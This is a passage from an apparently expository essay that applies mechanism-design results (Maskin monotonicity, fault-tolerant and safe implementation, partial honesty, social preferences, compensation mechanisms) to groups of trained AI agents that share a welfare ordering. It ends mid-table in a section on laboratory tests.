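Monotonicity holds because any two states have at least one aligned agent in common. Each state has at least n − m aligned agents, which is more than half, so the two aligned groups overlap. If *a* is best in the first state, an agent aligned in both states ranks it first there. If *a* then falls in nobody's ranking, that agent still ranks it first in the second state. Since the agent is aligned there too, *a* is still best.

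No veto power holds because at least two agents are aligned. If all agents but one rank *a* first, at least one of those agents is aligned, so *a* is best in the shared ordering.

For example, suppose there are three agents, x is the best outcome, and agent 3 is misaligned and wants y. All three falsely report that y is best and that agent 1 is misaligned and wants x. Under the canonical mechanism, agent 1 can't obtain x by dissenting, because according to the report it already prefers x to y. Agent 2 can, because according to the report it is aligned and prefers y. Agent 2 actually prefers x, so it dissents, and the false report is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

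A simple majority vote would not do this. If all three agents vote for y, none of them can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium even though two of them prefer x. Letting one agent choose also fails if that agent is agent 3.

The bound cannot be relaxed. With four agents and two misaligned, two states can look like this:

| | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 3 and 4 | Higher W |
|---|---|---|---|
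| **State 1** | prefer x (aligned) | prefer y (misaligned) | x |
| **State 2** | prefer x (misaligned) | prefer y (aligned) | y |

Each agent's ranking is the same in both states, so any mechanism with these outcomes must fail in one of the states, even if it uses lotteries, as with the selfish agents choosing between x and y. In effect, each pair claims to represent the social ordering, and their behaviour doesn't show which pair does.

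### Agents that may do anything

This derivation assumes that members of the misaligned minority respond optimally and that the other agents know their preferences. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, drops both assumptions. Up to k players are "faulty" and may do anything, and neither the designer nor the other players know who they are. Eliaz borrowed the idea from computer science, where engineers design networks that keep computing correctly when some processors fail.

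One of Eliaz's readings of the model fits trained agents closely. In this reading, the non-faulty players are a majority with identical preferences, and the faulty players are a minority whose preferences nobody else knows.

In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, each player's choice must be a best response whatever the faulty players do, as long as the remaining players keep to their equilibrium choices. The mechanism must also produce a desirable outcome when up to k players depart from the equilibrium, which the first requirement doesn't guarantee. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others do, but one faulty player who bids too much can take the item from the person who values it most. Letting one agent choose the outcome has the same weakness, since that agent may be faulty.

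Eliaz replaces Maskin monotonicity with k-monotonicity. If an outcome stops being desirable, there must be some alternative that more than k players previously liked no better, and at least one of those players must now prefer it. A shared ordering easily satisfies this. When the best outcome changes, all n agents previously liked the new one no better than the old, and all n now prefer it. Eliaz's theorem then gives a fault-tolerant mechanism when n ≥ 3 and k < n/2 − 1. The table compares the largest numbers that the two results allow:

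| Agents | Misaligned agents with known preferences | Faulty agents that may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are close, but the guarantee in the last column is weaker in one respect. With five agents and one possible fault, Eliaz's mechanism follows the report of any four agents who agree. If only three agree, the other two can change the outcome by naming the same alternative, provided that the majority's report implies neither of them prefers it. In any other case, the agent who names the highest number chooses the outcome.

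Suppose all five agents report the wrong state. An agent that thinks a faulty agent might happen to name the right outcome would want to name it too, so the false report is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium. But if every agent expects no faults, the false report is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because the restriction that prevents an agent from doing damage alone also prevents it from correcting a false consensus alone.

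Eliaz acknowledges these leftover equilibria but argues that players are unlikely to settle on them, because each would have to know exactly what the others predict about the faulty players. This argument is reasonable for strangers but weaker for copies of one model, which may well all predict that nobody will make a mistake.

### When no agent knows the whole state

So far the agents have known everything relevant. Suppose instead that two agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Decision A is right if the bits match and decision B is right if they differ. Both agents value a right decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0. They report their bits, and the system chooses A if the reports match and B otherwise.

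Honest reporting is an equilibrium and always produces the right decision. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to report 0 whatever they see. The system then always chooses A, which is right half the time. Neither agent can improve on this alone, because an agent can't tell from its own bit whether the two match, and the other agent's constant report adds no information. Any strategy it switches to is still right half the time.

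No mechanism can remove this equilibrium as long as A and B are the only possible outcomes. With any set of messages and any number of rounds, if one agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its bit, the decision can't depend on that bit either, so the decision is right half the time whatever the other agent does. It is therefore always an equilibrium for both agents to ignore their bits. Letting one agent choose also gives 50 per cent, since that agent has seen only one bit.

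When agents have different information, economists replace Nash equilibrium with Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can on average given what it knows. Maskin and Sjostrom report that incentive compatibility then becomes a necessary condition, and that the results otherwise closely resemble those for agents that know the state. A shared ordering ensures incentive compatibility if the system picks the best outcome given all the reports, because lying can then only make it pick an outcome suited to false information, which no agent wants.

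The two-bit example violates Bayesian monotonicity, the counterpart of Maskin's condition. Roughly, the condition requires that whenever misleading reports would lead to a wrong outcome, some agent has an alternative that it would prefer in that situation but not if everyone were honest. In the example, every alternative is also right half the time, so no agent wants to object.

A fallback worth 0.6 whatever the bits are would give the agents such an alternative. If either agent can call for it, ignoring the bits is no longer an equilibrium, because 0.6 is better than 0.5. But under this simple rule, both agents calling for the fallback is a new equilibrium, since neither can cancel the other's call. It may be easier to break the tie. Each agent is indifferent when the other ignores its bit, so even a very slight preference for honest reporting would make it report what it saw.

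### Imperfect copies of the ordering

Training is unlikely to give every agent exactly W. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, provide a way to separate the resulting losses from the others. In a delegation game, each human principal has one agent that acts for it, and the agents play a game whose outcome also determines the principals' payoffs. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well this works:

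- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to a best response.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match one another. It is 1 only when they are identical.
- **Collective capability** is how much better the agents do than the worst equilibrium, as a share of the gap between that equilibrium and the best possible outcome.

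To study copies of a social ordering, let every principal value W, so that individual alignment measures the quality of each copy. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the welfare the principals lose. For perfect copies it reduces to

loss ≤ (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)

Here w* is the best possible welfare, w₀ is welfare in the worst exact equilibrium, w_ε is the worst welfare that can result when agents make mistakes of size ε, and CC is collective capability. In the Whiff and Poof example, w* is 10 and w₀ is 3.75, which is their welfare in the equilibrium where they randomise. If neither pushes, they get 6, so collective capability is 0.36. The loss of 4 relative to w* comes entirely from the second term, and better copies would not reduce it.

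Small mistakes can also lead to much worse outcomes. Suppose agents adjust their choices in turn, and at each point one change raises W by 10% while any other reduces it to 0. If W starts at 1, fifty of these increases would take it past 100. But an agent that is content with nine-tenths of what it could get has no reason to make the first change, so the group can stay at 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, some game has ideal equilibria but near-worst outcomes once agents make mistakes of that size.

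When the copies differ even slightly, the good equilibrium may disappear. In a version of the Traveller's Dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and W is the lower of the two. If both agents have exact copies of W, both naming 100 is an equilibrium. But suppose each copy has a small bias, so that an agent adds 2 to its valuation if it named the lower number and subtracts 2 if it named the higher. Naming 99 against 100 is then worth 101, while naming 100 is worth only 100. Naming one less than the other agent is better in the same way against every number down to 3, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that collective alignment can come arbitrarily close to 1 while the only equilibrium loses nearly everything.

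Their simulations are more encouraging. In random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average welfare rose with each measure when the others were held at 0.9, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited observations. To estimate capabilities, an observer has to see how the agents act both alone and together. A developer might therefore find it easier to verify that its agents have good copies of W than that they will coordinate.

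Errors that are independent across agents partly cancel. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, model each AI's utility for every action and state as a random draw between 0 and 1 whose average is the user's true utility. With k AIs, |A| actions and |Y| states, the average of their utilities is within ε of the truth everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

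k > [ln(2|A||Y|) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

For ten actions, ten states, an error of at most 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, this requires 415 AIs. Multiplying the number of action–state pairs by a thousand raises the number of AIs only to 761, while halving the permitted error instead raises it from 415 to 1,659.

The misaligned-minority bound also assumes that copies err independently. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of ranking the wrong outcome first, the chance that most copies are wrong is 2.8 per cent with three copies and about 0.03 per cent with eleven. Even then, the bound applies only if the agents know which copies are wrong.

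AI providers whose utilities average out close to the user's serve the user well only if the mechanism makes use of that average. In one of the settings that Collina and colleagues study, providers commit to how their systems will converse, and the user tests them all and picks the best. If some weighted average of the providers' utilities is within ε of the user's, then in every equilibrium the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would provide. If the user got less, any provider could get chosen by offering what the perfectly aligned AI would offer. No provider gains by doing so in equilibrium, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their utilities. But the switch would raise the user's utility by more than 2ε, so it would also have to raise an average that stays within ε of the user's.

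This result requires competition. In one example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge whose utility is the sum of theirs. If each chooses what to reveal as though the other didn't exist, the judge's expected utility is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

The experiments cast some doubt on whether the copies' errors are independent. Collina and colleagues rephrased a prompt in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect copies of a target, then looked for the best weighted combination. Its mean squared error was about 52 per cent lower than the best single copy's for ethical judgements and over 70 per cent lower for film ratings. But the simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single copy. A simple average should have done well if the errors were independent and centred on the truth. Copies made by rephrasing one prompt to one model probably share many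 of that model's errors.

Errors that all agents share are the hardest for a mechanism to correct. If all agents have the same wrong ordering V, then under any rules, the outcome that V ranks highest among those they can reach is an equilibrium, just as the best reachable outcome is an equilibrium when they share W. The designer can only choose rules that make the bad outcomes that V ranks highly unreachable, which requires knowing in advance where V is wrong.

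### Limiting the harm when an agent deviates

The rules that eliminate bad equilibria most easily also give single agents the most power. If one agent chooses the outcome, that agent's mistake can produce the worst outcome. To guard against this, Gavan and Penta (2025), in *Safe implementation*, have the designer specify which outcomes are acceptable in each state, for example all those with W above some floor. The mechanism must fully implement the rule, and the outcome must still be acceptable if up to k agents depart from any equilibrium.

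Suppose two agents run a plant and both value W:

| | Run | Slow down | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plant is sound** | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| **Plant is leaking** | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The designer wants the best outcome in each state and never wants one agent's mistake to push W below 3. This is impossible if the only options are to run or shut down. If we change the messages one at a time, from ones that keep the plant running to ones that shut it down, at some point a single change must turn "run" into "shut down". If the plant is sound, the messages just before that change are an equilibrium, because running is the best outcome, and one agent's mistake would reduce W from 10 to 0. The same argument applies to any rule that picks a single outcome per state. Gavan and Penta show that if only the selected outcome is acceptable, the designer can only implement a rule that selects the same outcome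 in every state.

With slowing down as a third option, a simple mechanism works:

| | B says run | B says shut down |
|---|---|---|
| **A says run** | run | slow down |
| **A says shut down** | slow down | shut down |

In a sound plant, saying "run" is better whatever the other agent says (10 rather than 7, or 7 rather than 0). In a leaking plant, saying "shut down" is better (10 rather than 4, or 4 rather than 0). Each state therefore has one equilibrium, which gives the best outcome. If one agent makes a mistake, the plant only slows down.

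Slowing down works because it is acceptable in both states and attractive enough to break a false consensus. The general condition, which Gavan and Penta call comonotonicity, applies when a desirable outcome doesn't fall in anyone's ranking relative to the outcomes that were acceptable in the old state. That outcome must then stay desirable, and everything that was acceptable must stay acceptable. An agent can therefore challenge a consensus only by asking for something that would do no serious harm if the consensus were correct.

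With three or more agents, comonotonicity and a stricter version of no veto power are sufficient for any k below n/2. Agents with a shared ordering generally fail the stricter version, because they all agree on the best of any set of acceptable outcomes, even a set that belongs to the wrong state. Gavan and Penta show that the stricter version isn't needed if the mechanism can use lotteries and there are finitely many outcomes. The strong form of comonotonicity is then enough for k below n/2 − 1, provided that not all agents are indifferent between a desirable outcome and an acceptable alternative. A later paper by Chopra, Gavan and Penta, *Safe implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium*, gives a related condition for agents that randomise.

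Safety is much harder to achieve when agents can have any preferences. Gavan and Penta consider the case where any combination of strict rankings is possible and there are at least as many agents as outcomes. They show that no rule that picks one outcome per state can then guarantee, for every number of deviations, that nobody gets their least preferred outcome. The plant mechanism still limits the damage from one misaligned agent. If B always wants the opposite of the outcome with the highest W, A's best response remains the right answer. The plant then slows down, and W is 7 or 4, compared with 0 in both states if B alone chose.

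## Honesty, altruism and spite inside a mechanism

In the two-bit example, a very slight preference for honest reporting stopped the agents from ignoring their bits. When the agents know the state, the same slight preference lets a designer implement rules that Maskin's theorem shows cannot be implemented with selfish agents. Slight altruism or spite can make a mechanism that works well for selfish agents fail.

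### Telling the truth when a lie gains nothing

Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, consider mechanisms in which each agent reports the state. A partially honest agent strictly prefers reporting the true state to a false one if, given the others' messages, the truth leads to an outcome it likes at least as much. Otherwise it cares only about outcomes, so it will lie for any gain, however small.

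With three or more agents, one partially honest agent is enough for a designer to implement every rule that satisfies no veto power, even if the rule isn't monotonic. The designer has to know that such an agent exists but not which one it is. As in the canonical mechanism, each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. There are two rules:

1. If all agents, or all but one, announce the same state θ and the same outcome a, and a is desirable in θ, the outcome is a.
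2. Otherwise, whoever announces the highest number gets the outcome it names.

A lone dissenter from a consensus can therefore never change the outcome, whereas in the canonical mechanism it sometimes can.

The seven voters from the discussion of Maskin's theorem show why this helps. When two of them swapped b and c, the winner changed from a to b, although a had fallen in nobody's ranking. Suppose all seven still report the old rankings and outcome a. Selfish voters have no reason to deviate. But if one partially honest voter reports the true rankings instead, a still wins because the other six agree. That voter prefers to get the same outcome without lying, so the unanimous lie is not an equilibrium.

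Six agents lying while one honestly dissents is not an equilibrium either. Any of the six could break the agreement, name a high number and get its favourite outcome. All six would refrain only if outcome *a* were their favourite, in which case the no-veto-power condition would make *a* desirable. Unanimous truth-telling is an equilibrium, because nobody can change the outcome alone and nobody gains by lying.

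Maximising W can violate the no-veto-power condition, and this mechanism may then fail. For example, if agents A and B each prefer x by 1 and C prefers y by 5, y has the higher W even though two of the three agents rank x first. If only C is honest, A and B can both report the state in which x is best. This is a bad equilibrium, because C's truthful report does not change the outcome and A and B already have their favourite. The problem disappears if the outcomes include money that every agent wants, because the no-veto-power condition then holds automatically.

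The no-veto-power condition is sufficient for implementation but not necessary. With three or more agents, one honest agent also allows a designer to implement the Nash bargaining solution, even though it violates the condition. The core of a coalitional game, which contains the outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by acting alone, is harder to implement. The designer can implement it if they know that every agent is partially honest, but not if they know only that at least one is.

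Dutta and Sen also show that any probability of honesty above zero is enough. Suppose one particular agent is partially honest with probability ε and everyone else is selfish. If the group settles on a lie, the honest version of that agent will report the truth instead. Any other agent can then name its own favourite outcome and a high number. It gets that outcome if the first agent turns out to be honest, because the consensus then has two dissenters. Otherwise it is the only dissenter and the outcome doesn't change. Since this deviation carries no risk, the lie can be an equilibrium only if all the other agents already get their favourite outcome.

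### Pairs of agents and fully honest groups

With only two agents, honesty removes the need for monotonicity, but for each disagreement between their reports, the designer still needs an outcome that wouldn't reward either agent for lying.

Suppose agent 1 prefers x, agent 2 prefers y, and the rule treats both agents and both options alike, so it must accept both x and y. Agent 1 must be unable to obtain x in the equilibrium that produces y, or it would do so. Likewise, agent 2 must be unable to obtain y in the equilibrium that produces x. If agent 1 acts as in the x equilibrium and agent 2 acts as in the y equilibrium, agent 2's choice rules out x and agent 1's rules out y, so no outcome is left. Dutta and Sen prove that the same conflict arises with any even number of options, even if both agents are partially honest.

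Honesty still helps when there are only two agents. Without it, if the agents may hold any strict rankings, the only efficient rules a designer can implement are dictatorships. With one partially honest agent, the designer can implement a rule that lets each agent reject its least favourite of three options and accepts any remaining option unless both agents prefer another.

If there are at least three agents and all of them are partially honest, a much simpler mechanism works in some settings. Suppose the agents are dividing computing time, and each cares only about its own share. Everyone reports the state. If all agree, they get the division that the rule selects for that state. If exactly one dissents, it gets the share it would have had by agreeing, and the others get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. An agent's report therefore never affects its own share, so telling the truth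 is a strictly dominant strategy for a partially honest agent. The mechanism needs no integer game, and truth-telling is its only equilibrium.

Even slight altruism breaks this mechanism. Suppose three agents all report the same false state, which gives them 4 hours each. If one reports the truth instead, it keeps its 4 hours, but the other two lose 8 hours in total. An agent that cares about the others' payoffs and uses honesty only to break ties will go along with the lie. Training agents to be honest and training them to value W can therefore work against each other.

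### Honesty about only some people

Dutta and Sen's honest agent cares about reporting everyone's preferences truthfully. In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017) allow narrower standards of honesty, under which an agent always wants to report its own preferences truthfully but may not mind misreporting those of some other agents.

Suppose voter 1 is the only honest voter among the seven, and cares only about reporting its own ranking truthfully. Its ranking didn't change when two other voters swapped b and c, so it can repeat the old rankings without lying about its own. It has no reason to dissent, and a still wins.

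Lombardi and Yoshihara find that Maskin monotonicity becomes necessary again under three conditions:

- Each agent's ranking can change independently of the others'.
- Any one agent might be the only honest one.
- For every agent, there is some agent that doesn't mind misreporting its ranking.

The result follows from changing the rankings one agent at a time. At each step, the only honest agent might be one that doesn't mind misreporting the changed ranking. Honesty then gives that agent no reason to deviate from the old equilibrium, so the equilibrium outcome must remain desirable unless it falls in the changed ranking.

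The third condition fails if all agents want to report the same agent's ranking correctly. For example, agent 1 may want to report the rankings of agents 1 and 2 correctly, agent 2 those of all three agents, and agent 3 those of agents 1 and 3. All of them want to report agent 1's ranking correctly, so the equivalence with Maskin monotonicity no longer follows.

A developer might train each agent to be honest about its own owner's wishes without considering what the agent says about other people's wishes. If all agents have this narrow standard, Maskin's restrictions apply almost as they would to selfish agents.

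### Simpler mechanisms and responsible agents

Fines allow a simple mechanism even for two agents. In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) give one agent control of the outcome and use the other to check the first agent's report.

In the energy authority's problem, oil is the right fuel in state 1 and gas in state 2, but Alice prefers gas to oil in both. The authority can let Alice's report decide the fuel and fine her if Bob's report doesn't match. Bob's report affects neither the fuel nor his own money, so if he has any preference for honesty he tells the truth. Alice then tells the truth too, provided the fine outweighs what she would gain from the wrong fuel. Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium. The method works even if the state doesn't affect anyone's preferences, so it can also choose between x and y by the sum of payoffs.

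The designer has to know which agent is honest, unless both are, but doesn't have to be certain that this agent will report the true state. If Bob has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the wrong state, lying raises Alice's chance of being fined from 10 to 90 per cent, so the fine has to be more than 1.25 times what she would gain by lying, instead of just more than that gain.

A majority vote among three honest agents is less reliable. Suppose the designer follows any two matching reports and fines everyone heavily if all three differ. Truth-telling is the only equilibrium in which no agent randomises. But Holden and colleagues describe another equilibrium for when the true state is 1, in which one agent reports state 2 and the other two choose at random between 2 and 3. An agent that switched to the truth would risk making all three reports differ and triggering the fine.

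The mechanism with one fine works only if the honest agent doesn't care about the other's fine. If Bob gives Alice's payoff some weight and the fine is large, he would rather repeat her lie than see her pay. It is then an equilibrium for both to report state 2 when the true state is 1. A spiteful Bob would contradict her whatever she said. Paying the fine to a third agent, Carol, would solve the problem if Bob cared equally about Alice and Carol, because his report would then only move money between them.

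Dogan (2017), in *Eliciting the socially optimal allocation from responsible agents*, replaces the preference for telling the truth with a preference about outcomes. The designer must allocate objects without money, and the agents know the socially optimal allocation but the designer doesn't. A responsible agent cares first about its own object. If two allocations give it equally good objects, it prefers the one closer to the optimum. Allocation A is closer than allocation B if every agent who gets its optimal object in B also gets it in A, and at least one more agent gets its optimal object in A.

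A responsible agent considers the group only when its own interests aren't at stake, so its motive is close to a very small social weight. Dogan shows that the designer can obtain the optimal allocation if at least three agents are responsible, even without knowing which ones. Dutta and Sen require only one honest agent, but under Dogan's result, a developer who has trained agents to value good outcomes wouldn't also have to train them to value truthful messages.

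### Agents that repay kindness and unkindness

So far the designer has known something useful about the agents' motives. A designer who knows less may prefer a mechanism whose results don't depend on them. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, study agents with intention-based preferences, which reward good intentions and punish bad ones:

utility = own expected payoff + y × (own kindness) × (the other's kindness)

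Here y is the weight the agent gives to reciprocity. An agent's kindness is the other's expected payoff minus a reference payoff halfway between the most and the least the agent could have given the other, leaving aside strategies that are worse for both. If the other is unkind, the product of the two kindness terms is positive when the agent is unkind too.

Their example is a sale in which the buyer values a good at 20 or 100 and the seller's cost is 0 or 80. All four combinations are equally likely, and each party knows only its own figure. Trade is efficient unless the value is 20 and the cost 80. To get efficient trade from selfish parties who can refuse to take part, a designer has to add a subsidy averaging 5. The table shows two ways of doing this:

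| Buyer's value, seller's cost | Standard version: buyer pays, seller receives | Insured version: buyer pays, seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 0 | 22.5, 27.5 | 20, 40 |
| 20, 80 (no trade) | −2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |
| 100, 0 | 47.5, 52.5 | 60, 40 |
| 100, 80 | 72.5, 77.5 | 60, 80 |

In the standard version, a buyer who values the good at 100 expects a payoff of 40 whether it tells the truth or claims a value of 20. The false claim lowers the seller's payoff by 10 on average, so the buyer can punish the seller without lowering its own expected payoff. The buyer also has a motive to punish, because the seller's truthfulness counts as unkind in the model. A truthful seller maximizes its own payoff when it could have helped the buyer by always reporting a low cost. Truth-telling therefore stops being an equilibrium if either party cares even slightly about reciprocity.

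In the insured version, the seller gets 40 if its cost is 0 and nothing if its cost is 80, whatever the buyer reports. The buyer likewise gets 40 or nothing, whatever the seller reports. Neither can help or harm the other by misreporting, so each acts as if it were selfish. Bierbrauer and Netzer call this the insurance property. They prove that if a rule has this property and gives selfish agents a reason to be truthful, truth-telling is an equilibrium whatever weight the agents give to reciprocity. The same reasoning covers altruism, spite and dislike of inequality, because these motives affect an agent's choice only if that choice can affect someone else's payoff.

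In the insured version, the subsidy still averages 5 but varies between −20 and 20, so somebody has to cover the deficits. The result is also only partial implementation, because there may be other equilibria. Bierbrauer and Netzer cite an experiment by Björn Bartling and Netzer in which a second-price auction and an insured version of it were equally efficient.

If the designer knows exactly how strongly the agents reciprocate, it can use this motive. Suppose each agent has a button that takes extra money from the other. Leaving the button alone is kind, and the designer can set the amount so that this kindness makes the other agent value both payoffs equally. Each agent then wants to maximise the total. In the trade example, the seller's kindness is a quarter of the extra charge it could have made, and the buyer values both payoffs equally when y times this kindness is 1. If y is 0.2, the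 charge has to be 20. With such buttons, a designer can implement any efficient rule as an equilibrium, provided that both agents reciprocate and the model doesn't cap kindness too tightly. But a selfish agent would press its button, so the method fails if some agents may be selfish. Bierbrauer and Netzer find that their results extend to agents who keep their own y private, provided that every agent's y is sure to exceed some positive minimum.

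### Using differences in altruism and spite

In *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, Daske and March (2024) assume that agents care about payoffs and not intentions. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. The weights may differ between recipients, and negative weights represent spite. Only the agent knows its weights and how much it values the outcomes.

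Daske and March prove that any group of at least three agents can always reach the outcome with the highest total payoff, in an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth, everyone wants to take part, and no money comes from outside. They combine two mechanisms that run at the same time.

The "terms of trade" select the outcome:

1. Each agent reports what the possible outcomes are worth to it.
2. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total according to the reports.
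3. Every agent pays every other agent the amount that it can expect to get from the outcome, given the other's report.

Suppose that telling the truth instead of lying lowers agent 1's payoff from the outcome by 1 and raises agent 2's expected payoff by 3. Agent 2 then pays agent 1 an extra 3. Agent 1 gains 2 overall, which equals the increase in their combined payoff, and agent 2's expected payoff after the payment is unchanged. Since agent 1's report doesn't affect anyone else's expected payoff after payments, agent 1 has no altruistic or spiteful reason to lie.

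Some agents might still prefer to stay out. In the trade example, a subsidy solved this problem. Daske and March instead use "participation-stimulating transfers", which depend only on how much the agents say they care about each other. Their simplest example has two players, each equally likely to be selfish or to give the other's payoff half the weight of its own (λ = 1). A third agent acts as banker. The table shows what the two players receive:

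| | Agent 2 says "selfish" | Agent 2 says "altruist" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 says "selfish"** | −1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Agent 1 says "altruist"** | −2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Saying "selfish" always gives a player 1 more, so a selfish player says it and expects to gain 0.5. Saying "altruist" always gives the other player 3 more. An altruist values that at 1.5, which is more than the 1 it gives up, so it says "altruist". It expects to lose 0.5 while the other player gains 1.5, so its expected utility is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. Both types therefore want to play, even though the average receipt across them is zero.

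The banker pays out or collects the difference, and breaks even on average. If it also charges each player a fee of 0.1, and the players don't care about the banker's payoff, a selfish player still gains 0.4, an altruist gains 0.1 and the banker gains 0.2. The three monetary payoffs always sum to zero, yet all three participants expect to be better off by their own standards.

Multiplying every payment by the same number multiplies these gains, so they can outweigh any loss from the terms of trade, but the payments may have to be very large. To make up for a loss of 20, an altruist that gains 0.1 needs payments 200 times as large, and it would then owe 420 whenever it met a selfish player. Daske and March acknowledge that limited budgets restrict the method and that it is likely to appeal less to agents that dislike risk.

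With two agents, the transfers cannot work without an outside source of money. Whatever one agent gains, the other loses, and each values its own money more than the other's. Every type of both agents would therefore have to expect to gain money, which is impossible when the transfers sum to zero. The transfers also fail if everyone knows how altruistic the others are, because the gains come from the chance of meeting a different type.

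Daske and March point out that an outsider can use the same game to extract money from a group that joins willingly. In the example with the fee, an altruistic agent loses its owner an average of 0.6 per game while doing what it prefers.

### What the results require of trained agents

These theorems all assume the agents' motives, but a developer has to produce them. A preference for honesty that only breaks ties may be hard to train by rewarding results alone, because it affects behaviour only when the truth and the lie give the agent equally good results. The developer would have to reward truthful messages directly when it knows the state. This preference also has to be stronger than any other slight preference that applies to ties. If an agent has learned a somewhat stronger preference for agreeing with the group, the unanimous lie is an equilibrium again.

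Several agents from the same developer may not provide much more security than one. If five agents each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being honest, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is honest. If they are copies of one model, the chance is still 50 per cent. Copies also undermine the result that a small chance of honesty is enough. A selfish copy can infer that the others are selfish too, so it gains nothing by betting that one of them will dissent honestly.

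The insurance property requires the least of training, since neither the designer nor the agents need to know how altruistic or spiteful anyone is. Bierbrauer and Netzer's buttons require more, because the designer has to be sure that every agent reciprocates to some minimum degree and that none is selfish, though the designer doesn't have to know how strong each agent's motive is.

Daske and March's transfers require the agents and the designer to have good estimates of how common each motive is. In the example with a fee of 0.1, altruists want to play only if more than 46 per cent of players are altruists, and the banker makes money only if fewer than 55 per cent are. The banker would lose money if an update made 60 per cent of the agents altruistic, so the designer would have to recalculate the payments whenever retraining changed the agents' motives.

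## Transfers and staged mechanisms for the Prisoner's Dilemma

A fine of 3 for defecting makes selfish agents cooperate in the running example, but a designer has to know the payoffs to set it. The economist Hal Varian proposed in 1994 that the agents, who do know them, should set the payments. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, describe how his compensation mechanism works in this game:

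1. Each agent makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating, and both see the offers.
2. Each agent cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates collects what the other offered.

The designer only has to observe who cooperated and enforce the payments.

### Why each agent offers 2

Write a for A's offer to B, and b for B's offer to A. The payoffs in the second stage are then:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
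|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 − a + b, 3 + a − b | b, 5 − b |
| **A defects** | 5 − a, a | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A does at least as well by cooperating when b is 2 or more. If B defects, b only has to be 1 or more. Any offer above 2 therefore makes cooperation A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. With offers of exactly 2, the table becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
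| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both agents cooperate and the two payments cancel out. If A withdraws its offer while B's stands, B defects. A's best response is then to cooperate and collect B's payment, which gives it 2 rather than the 1 it would get by defecting. A has saved a payment of 2 but lost B's cooperation, which was worth 3 to it. Offering any other amount below 2 has the same result, and offering more than 2 only costs A more money.

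This argument uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the agents' choices to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even those it never does. An agent therefore can't rely on a threat it would be unwilling to carry out.

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium here leads to mutual cooperation. An agent can ensure that the other cooperates by offering slightly more than 2, then defect and keep almost 3, so each agent must get at least 3 in equilibrium. Since payments only move money between the agents, W can't exceed 6, and it reaches 6 only if both cooperate. Making no offers and defecting is not an equilibrium, because A could offer 2.1, defect, and get 2.9 instead of 1. The mechanism therefore fully implements mutual cooperation, unlike repeating the game.

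An agent offered exactly 2 is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if the other cooperates, and the equilibrium requires it to cooperate. If it defected, its partner would want to offer slightly more than 2, but there is no smallest amount above 2. The problem is more serious when offers must be whole numbers. Both agents may offer 3, each expecting the other to defect if indifferent, which is harmless. But there can also be a bad equilibrium in which both offer 2, B defects, and A gets only 2. Raising its offer to 3 would not help A, since 3 + 2 − 3 is also 2. If offers can move in steps of 0.1, A would raise its offer to 2.1 and get 2.9, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

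The full-implementation result also depends on the payoffs. In the variant where a lone cooperator loses 4, an agent must offer more than 5 to be sure that the other cooperates. Even if it then defects, it ends up with less than 0, whereas mutual defection gives it 1. Making no offers and defecting is therefore an equilibrium, although cooperative equilibria also exist with equal offers between 2 and 5. Mutual defection also survived in this variant when both agents cared only about W.

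Agents who care about W need smaller transfers to cooperate. In the original game, an offer of 2 − λ is enough to get an agent with social weight λ to cooperate. At λ = 1 each agent has to offer only 1, and at λ = 2 they don't need the mechanism.

### Laboratory tests of the compensation mechanism

James Andreoni and Varian tested the mechanism on people in 1999. Charness and colleagues report that the two players got 6 and 7 if both cooperated, and 3 and 4 if both defected. A lone defector got 9 or 11, depending on the role, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In theory, the first player should offer 4 and the second 3. If offers must be whole numbers, offers of 5 and 4 are also an equilibrium, in which cooperating is strictly better for both players. Players cooperated 26 per cent of the time without offers and 50 per cent of the time with them.

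Charness and colleagues ran a harder test with 144 students recruited for high grades or for studying mathematics or science. The students played 25 rounds of one of three asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas, with changing partners. With the offers that theory predicts in these games, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the second stage, so the players also have to coordinate.

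| | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers | Mutual cooperation after offers that theory says should produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 16% | 54% | 54% |
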